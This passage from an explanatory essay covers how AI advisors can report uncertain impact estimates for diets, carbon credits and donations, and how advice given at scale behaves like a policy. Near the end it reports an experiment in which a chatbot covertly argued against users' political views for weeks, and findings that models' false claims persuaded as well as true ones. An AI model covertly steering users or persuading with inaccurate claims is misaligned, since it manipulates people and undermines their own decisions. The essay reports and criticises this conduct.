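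In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models, as a rule of thumb, to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It also asked them to be more explicit when they were less sure or when a mistake would do more harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

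The 2025 version also ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking suits questions with a single correct answer, but it is harder to apply to impact estimates. If the true effect of giving up chicken is 14 birds, a confident "16" is wrong and "9 to 21" is right. A model that dropped the range to sound more confident would give a worse answer.

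*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic wants its Claude models to express neither more nor less confidence than they have, even if that conflicts with the position of an official body. Claude also shouldn't create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. The constitution calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a form of dishonesty.

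By these standards, an assistant misleads someone who asks what their choice will change if it answers with a footprint, even a correct one. Answering "It depends on many factors" can be cowardly if the assistant could have given a range. Askell and colleagues also distinguish a weak duty to volunteer information from a stronger duty not to deceive. This suggests that an assistant can omit caveats that only add detail but should keep any whose absence would mislead.

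Models don't always follow these documents. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and says that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to it.

The way developers test models can also discourage honesty about uncertainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes OpenAI's argument that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. OpenAI suggests penalising wrong answers. For example, if a wrong answer costs three points and p is the chance of being right, a model gains by answering only when:

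p − 3 × (1 − p) > 0

That requires p to be above 75%. Tests of impact estimates need a different scoring rule, because "I don't know" is rarely the best answer when a model could give a range.

### Multiplying a range through

An impact estimate usually has several uncertain links, and an advisor needs to combine them into one range. Suppose a donation pays for vaccinations, and the links look like this:

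| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants reached | 160 | 200 | 250 |
| Share who would otherwise have missed the vaccine | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Deaths prevented per additional infant vaccinated | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| All three multiplied | 0.32 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

Suppose each true value has a one in ten chance of being below its low figure and a one in ten chance of being above its high figure. The range in the bottom row, 0.32 to 4.5 deaths prevented, is then too wide to report as the answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three links are at or below their low figures is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Usually, a higher value in one link partly offsets a low value in another.

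To combine the ranges, first work out how far each one extends from its middle value. The high figures are 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the middle, and the low figures are the middle divided by the same factors. Because the links multiply, their logarithms add, and independent errors in a sum combine through their squares:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 2.3

The range is then 1.2 / 2.3 to 1.2 × 2.3, or about 0.5 to 2.8 deaths prevented. This assumes that errors in each link follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The highest value is about five times the lowest, compared with 14 times in the bottom row of the table. The chance that the true figure is below 0.32 is about 2%, but a reader would assume it was 10% if the advisor described every range in the same way.

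The expected impact is about 1.5 deaths, higher than the middle figure of 1.2, because the true value can be further above the middle figure than below it. An advisor should say which of the two figures it is reporting.

The largest source of uncertainty is how many deaths each additional vaccination prevents. If the donor knew this exactly, the range would narrow from 0.5–2.8 to 0.8–1.9, whereas knowing exactly how many infants the charity would reach would narrow it only to 0.5–2.7. The advisor should therefore tell the donor about the uncertainty in deaths prevented and could leave out the uncertainty in the number of infants.

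This method gives too narrow a range if the links move together. For example, remote villages may have both fewer vaccinated children and more deaths from disease. If the advisor doesn't know how remote the villages are, the second and third links are likely to be both high or both low, and the true range is wider than 0.5 to 2.8. If all three links always move together, the bottom row of the table is correct.

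### Wording the estimate

An advisor should first make the counterfactual clear. "Sixteen fewer birds" could mean fewer than last year or fewer than if the person ate an average diet. Adding "than if you carried on eating chicken as you do now" removes the ambiguity. For a donation, the advisor should say whether it assumes the person would otherwise keep the money or give it to another charity.

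AI advisors should give the range before the best guess, because someone who sees "16 birds" first may remember only that. They should also round 15.96 birds (21 × 0.76) to 16, because nobody knows the answer to two decimal places.

The advisor should name the link in the causal chain that contributes most to the range of the estimate. Sometimes the person can resolve that uncertainty themselves. A traveller can look up what kind of project issued a carbon credit, and a shopper knows whether they are likely to replace chicken with beans or beef.

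A comparison helps if it involves something else the person could change. Someone worried about the emissions from their prompts can compare them with those from their food or travel. The comparison should use marginal impacts on both sides, not average footprints as in the Kellogg example of a prompt and a hamburger.

Vivid equivalents are riskier. Suppose an assistant tells a traveller that a one-tonne credit is like not driving 4,000 kilometres. That is correct for a tonne of emissions if the car emits 250 grams per kilometre, but if the credit represents only 0.16 tonnes of real savings, the equivalent distance is 640 kilometres. The comparison makes the claim more memorable but no more likely to be true, and it distracts from whether the credit is real. An assistant should use an equivalent only after adjusting the estimate for its least certain assumption.

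A caveat is worth including if it could change what the person does. Suppose someone would give up chicken to spare as few as five birds. The whole range of 9 to 21 is above that, so a paragraph about supply elasticities can't affect their decision. If they would do it only for 15 birds or more, the same uncertainty could change their decision. An assistant often won't know the person's threshold, but it can give the range and the main source of uncertainty, then offer more detail.

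### Three answers rewritten

Suppose someone asks whether giving up chicken for a year would make a difference. A poor answer might be:

> Every chicken you don't buy is a life saved, so you'll save 21 birds. But markets are complex, and your actual impact may vary.

The first sentence is too confident, and the second doesn't correct it, because "may vary" gives no idea of how much or in which direction. A better answer would be:

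> Yes. Farms will probably raise 9 to 21 fewer chickens than if you kept eating as many as the average American, and my best guess is 16. The main uncertainty is how much farms cut back when demand falls. You won't see the effect yourself, because it comes from a small chance of changing a large order. If you eat beans or tofu instead, your emissions should fall too, but replacing the chicken with beef would raise them a lot.

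A traveller asks whether a one-tonne credit would cancel out their share of a flight's emissions, which is also a tonne. A poor answer might be:

> Yes, as long as the credit is verified. That makes your flight carbon neutral, and it's like not driving for 4,000 kilometres!

"Verified" sounds reassuring, but auditors also verified the credits that later turned out to represent little or no real reduction. A better answer would be:

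> The credit probably won't cancel out your flight. In audits of past projects, a one-tonne credit represented an average of zero to 0.7 tonnes of real savings, depending on the type of project. The average across all six types was about 0.16 tonnes, which would leave most of your flight's emissions. What type of project is it? That matters most here. Newer credits may be better, but if you're still deciding whether to fly, I wouldn't count on one to make up for the flight.

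The third person asks what a $5,000 donation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo would achieve. This time, the poor answer is too vague:

> It's impossible to know what a single donation achieves, because charitable impact depends on many factors. You may want to research organisations that match your values.

This would be equally true of almost any charity, so it doesn't help the donor choose. A better answer would be:

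> GiveWell's 2026 estimates suggest that ten gifts like yours would prevent about 12 deaths compared with keeping the money. The middle half of its estimates runs from about 4 to 16, so there's an even chance the true number is outside that range. The number depends heavily on whether your money pays for extra nets or replaces what another funder would have spent. Giving cash to poor families is easier to verify, but GiveWell expects it to do less good per dollar.

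The answer describes ten gifts because "0.4 to 1.6 deaths" is hard to picture. It departs from the usual order and puts the best guess before the range, because the donor needs to know what GiveWell is estimating before they can make sense of "the middle half".

### Do honest numbers put people off?

There is some evidence that adding statistics or research findings to an appeal can reduce donations. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) found that people gave about twice as much after reading about one named girl as after reading statistics about millions of people in need. Adding the statistics to the girl's story also reduced donations. *The effect of effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2017) tested fundraising letters that included scientific evidence of a charity's impact. The evidence had no clear effect on average, but previous large donors gave more and previous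 small donors gave less.

So an assistant that reports honest estimates may persuade fewer people than one that tells moving stories. In Remshard's experiment, too, the personalised chatbot seemed to motivate people in some way other than by improving their knowledge.

But some numbers discourage people for bad reasons, and an assistant can avoid those without exaggerating. In *Insensitivity to the value of human life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. They valued the same aid more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Telling someone that their 21 chickens are one part in 450 million also makes the effect seem small by comparing it with a large total. "About 16 birds" is more encouraging and answers their question better.

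If people lose interest after hearing the right number, that isn't always a bad result. A traveller who learns that a credit saves very little may decide not to fly, or may spend the money on something more effective. An assistant that inflates a number to keep somebody motivated makes part of their decision for them. The new Model Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, allows a model to raise things a person may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what they might decide as a decision they have already made.

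The other worry is that people can't use ranges. *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) tested a similar question, whether people can use probabilities. Participants decided whether to pay to salt roads before a possible freeze. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a forecast temperature. Forecasting errors also reduced their trust less.

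Participants in that experiment made many similar decisions and could learn from the results, whereas someone who gives up chicken never finds out how many birds they spared. The study shows that ordinary people can use numerical uncertainty, but not that a range will improve a one-time decision. If a range confuses someone, an assistant can apply it to their decision, for example by explaining that even at the low end of the range, giving up chicken spares more than five birds.

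### When the question isn't about effects

Sometimes an accurate estimate doesn't answer the person's question. The chemist George may accept that someone else will take the weapons job if he refuses, and still ask whether he should do that kind of work. A wedding guest may know that the caterer has already cooked the chicken and still not want to eat it. An assistant can give the estimate briefly and then discuss integrity or complicity if that is the person's concern.

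An AI advisor should say so when it moves from a choice's effects to other reasons for making it, such as duty. If it first argues that the choice has a large effect, then appeals to duty when the estimate turns out to be small, it can look as if it would recommend the choice whatever the evidence showed. It is more honest to say that the expected effect is close to zero and that the person may still have other reasons to act.

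Hájek points out that most theories based on duty or virtue still give some weight to consequences. A promise may not bind someone if keeping it would be disastrous, and a charitable surgeon needs to know whether an operation will help the patient. But these theories depend less on consequences, so they can sometimes support clear advice when effects are too uncertain to estimate. For example, someone who has promised to cook a vegan meal for a friend has a good reason to do so, regardless of how much buying chicken instead would affect production.

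An advisor can estimate how setting an example influences other people. Suppose a person spares 16 birds by giving up chicken for a year, and each of their 20 friends has a 2% chance of doing the same because of them. On average, 0.4 friends would follow, sparing about six more birds. The 2% is invented, and a real estimate would need evidence about how often people copy their friends. Without that evidence, the advisor should say that the influence is unknown, not use it to make the total sound bigger.

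If someone asks whether they are doing their fair share to limit climate change, they need a different number from the marginal impact of one purchase. They could compare their total attributional footprint with an equal share of the emissions that a climate target allows. The assistant would still have to explain that an equal share is only one idea of fairness, and that some people think those who are richer or have emitted more in the past should do more.

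## When one advisor answers millions of people

An AI model gives much the same answer to everyone who asks, so choosing how it answers a common question is more like setting a policy than advising one person.

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, and call its decisions about how to respond "more like policies than individual choices". Their example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should probably answer. The passage covers who might be asking and whether they would misuse the reply, but not what happens when thousands of well-meaning people all follow the same good advice.

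In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Mowshowitz notes that Claude's constitution never explicitly discusses functional decision theory, under which agents treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. A model that answers the same question a million times is close to a literal case of this. But considering those answers together doesn't require an unusual decision theory, because a developer who changes the model affects all million answers through ordinary cause and effect.

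### Where the marginal estimate stops working

The effect of a piece of advice is a product of three terms:

total effect = people reached × share who change because of the advice × effect per person who changes

The first term counts people who ask the question, not everyone who uses the assistant. The second term excludes people who would have changed anyway. If 100,000 people ask whether giving up chicken matters, and 2% of them give it up for a year because of the answer, farms raise about 2,000 × 16 = 32,000 fewer birds.

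The figure of 16 is a marginal estimate, so it assumes that the rest of the market stays roughly as it is. For chicken, this assumption holds surprisingly well. If the elasticities are the same at every price and a share x of chicken eaters stop eating it, production falls by the fraction 1 − (1 − x)^0.76, where 0.76 is the cumulative elasticity factor.

| Share of chicken eaters who quit | Fewer birds per person who quits |
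|---|---|
| Almost none | 16.0 |
| 10% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 17.2 |
| All | 21.0 |

As more people follow the advice, the effect per person rises because fewer people are left to buy the cheaper meat. An assistant could tell millions of users "about 16 birds" without making the number wrong.

Closures follow demand less smoothly. A slaughterhouse might stay open after losing 5% of its birds but shut after losing 30%, and then every farm that supplied it has to find another buyer. Some of those farmers may have borrowed money to build their barns. An advisor whose answer removes a third of demand has to consider this, even though one shopper can reasonably ignore it.

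For charities, the marginal estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a charity can prevent a death for every $4,000 of the first $100 million it receives this year, and for every $10,000 of the next $200 million. It can't use more than that $300 million until next year. An assistant recommends it to everyone who asks where to donate, and 2% of them give $500 because of the recommendation.

| | Few users | Many users |
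|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 10,000 | 100 million |
| People who donate because of the advice | 200 | 2 million |
| Money raised | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| Deaths prevented, at $4,000 each | 25 | 250,000 |
| Deaths prevented, given the charity's limits | 25 | 45,000 |

With many users, multiplying the estimate for one donor by the number of donors gives a total more than five times too high, and $700 million sits in the bank. GiveWell directed $1.45 billion to its current top charities over 16 years, so a billion dollars is a lot for this kind of charity. The assistant told each donor that $500 would prevent an eighth of a death, which was true before it gave the advice but became false because so many people followed it. The assistant could avoid much of the problem by recommending a fund whose managers can move money between charities.

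### What happened with route advice

Navigation apps have had this problem for years. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes by motorway, while a back road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers an app sends down it. The first driver saves 10 minutes. If the app sends 1,000 drivers, the back road also takes 30 minutes, so none of them save any time and the people who live there are stuck in traffic. Sending 500 would save each driver five minutes, or 2,500 minutes in total, which is the largest total saving possible.

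Something like this happened in Leonia, New Jersey. In 2018, the town closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were directing commuters through it.

Google Maps also suggests routes that use less fuel. Google has estimated that these avoided about 2.9 million tonnes of emissions between late 2021 and the end of 2023. It compares the expected fuel use of each chosen route with that of the fastest route, then adds up the savings. Because the total is a sum of marginal estimates, it can miss the effect on other drivers, who might use less fuel if the suggestions move cars off a crowded road, or more if they move cars onto one.

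Navigation apps have one advantage over chatbots. Within minutes, an app can detect a traffic jam it helped cause and send the next driver another way. A chatbot that recommends a charity usually gets no such signal, because people donate later, on another website.

### Errors that everyone shares

If a million people each work out their own estimate, some will be too high and others too low, and most of the error disappears from the average. If they all ask the same assistant, it doesn't. For n people whose estimates each have a typical error of σ, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another:

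typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each estimate is typically off by 50%, the average of a million independent estimates is typically off by only 0.05%, while a single estimate shared by a million people is still off by 50%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the estimates leaves their average off by 16%, so asking several assistants may not help much if their developers trained them on the same web pages.

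For example, an assistant that misread Lusk and Norwood's price coefficient could tell people that giving up chicken spares 1.7 birds a year rather than 16. If a million people ask, and 5% of them would have given up chicken for 16 birds but not for 1.7, the mistake leads farms to raise about 800,000 more birds each year.

Askell and colleagues warn that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations". They give this as a reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement, but it is an equally good reason to check the figures Claude gives. Spending a week on the elasticity of chicken makes no sense for one shopper, but it makes a lot of sense for a developer, who can correct the answer for everybody at once.

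### How many people change their minds

The second term, the share who change, is the hardest to guess. Two recent experiments give very different impressions of it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. In one experiment, people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a professional fundraiser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the model gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

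The researchers had told the model to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Its success is encouraging for anyone who worries that facts about impact put donors off. But people also rated the model higher than the fundraisers on every other persuasion technique the researchers asked about, so the facts may not explain that success. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than giving away part of a salary.

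The effects faded, and about four and a half months later neither the model nor the fundraisers detectably affected a new decision about donating. In the experiments on political attitudes, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 after five to ten months. The same conversation may therefore do much more for donations than for diets, since a person can donate right after being persuaded but has to stay persuaded to give up chicken for a year.

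More worryingly, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. An assistant with a badly wrong estimate could therefore persuade as many people as one with a good estimate.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

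Support moved by about 1 percentage point over the eight weeks, which could be chance, although a more sensitive measure showed a small effect. The single conversation moved support by 21 points.

Limited reach explains part of the gap between the covert campaign and the open conversation. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. On the more sensitive measure, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign. Counting only people who received the covert arguments because of the campaign roughly doubles the campaign's effect, but the open conversation's effect is still about five times as large, so a passing mention seems to have much less effect than a real discussion.

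Someone who asks whether their own choice matters has started the discussion themselves, so the open conversation is the closer comparison. It is probably still too optimistic, because Velez and colleagues paid participants and measured opinions rather than behaviour. In Remshard's climate experiment, the personalised chatbot changed people's intentions only slightly, if at all.

### One person's effect or everyone's?

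Suppose a user asks what their $500 donation will achieve. Should the assistant describe the effect of that donation alone, or what would happen if everyone who asked did the same?

The argument for the first is that it answers the user's question. The user controls only one gift, and the effect of other people following the same advice is irrelevant if none of them will. Supporters of the second point out that an assistant advises many people. If it considers each gift only on its own, it can give two million people advice that would be right for any one of them alone and still leave $700 million unspent.

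The relevant group is the people who will actually follow the assistant's advice, so both sides are wrong to focus on one person or on everybody. If the assistant expects its users to give the charity $1 billion this year, the marginal impact of another $500 is close to zero, and it should say so. If it expects them to give $100,000, another $500 prevents an eighth of a death. In both cases the assistant reports the user's own marginal impact, but the counterfactual includes what it is telling everyone else. For chicken, the adjustment is too small to mention.

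A second figure, the group's combined impact, is useful when people can achieve something together that none of them can achieve alone. Chappell's two surgeons, for example, might each ask the same assistant which train to take. If each expects the other to catch the second train, advice based on marginal impact would send both to that train, although they would save more people by both catching the first. If they agree to let the assistant coordinate, it can suggest the first train to both. Similarly, if a campaign needs 10,000 members, the assistant could say that joining alone would achieve almost nothing, that 10,000 people together would probably win, and how many have joined so far. It shouldn't present the group's result as the effect of one person joining.

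### May an assistant steer people?

If small changes in wording can move thousands of donations, developers may be tempted to have assistants push people towards the choices that do the most good. In the charity example, tens of thousands more people could die if an assistant never mentions effective charities.

Developers mostly tell their models not to push views on users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and describes the goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". In one of its examples, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI rejects an answer that gives only the moral case for adoption, and approves one that mentions that adopting can save a life but also explains why some people choose a breeder. Askell and colleagues worry that, because Claude talks with so many people,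 nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

These rules allow an assistant to discuss effects. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering, so hiding a large difference between two charities would also be a problem. An assistant that lists only famous charities still influences where people donate.

A reasonable policy is to help people achieve the goal they already have. If someone wants to offset a flight, the assistant can mention that another way of spending the money would probably cut emissions more. If someone wants to replace beef with chicken for the climate, it can mention once that more birds will die, since they may care about that but not have thought of it. It shouldn't skew the climate estimate to make the swap look worse.

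Company interests are another reason for limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. This matters when someone asks a chatbot whether to use chatbots less.

Covert steering is the easiest kind to rule out. By Askell and colleagues' test, Claude is probably manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Covert steering may not work well either. In Velez's experiment, the covert chatbot shifted opinion by about one point, and people who used it were more likely to think it was biased and less willing to keep using it. An assistant that openly says "this charity would probably save more lives, and here is why" gives the user a claim they can check and reject.
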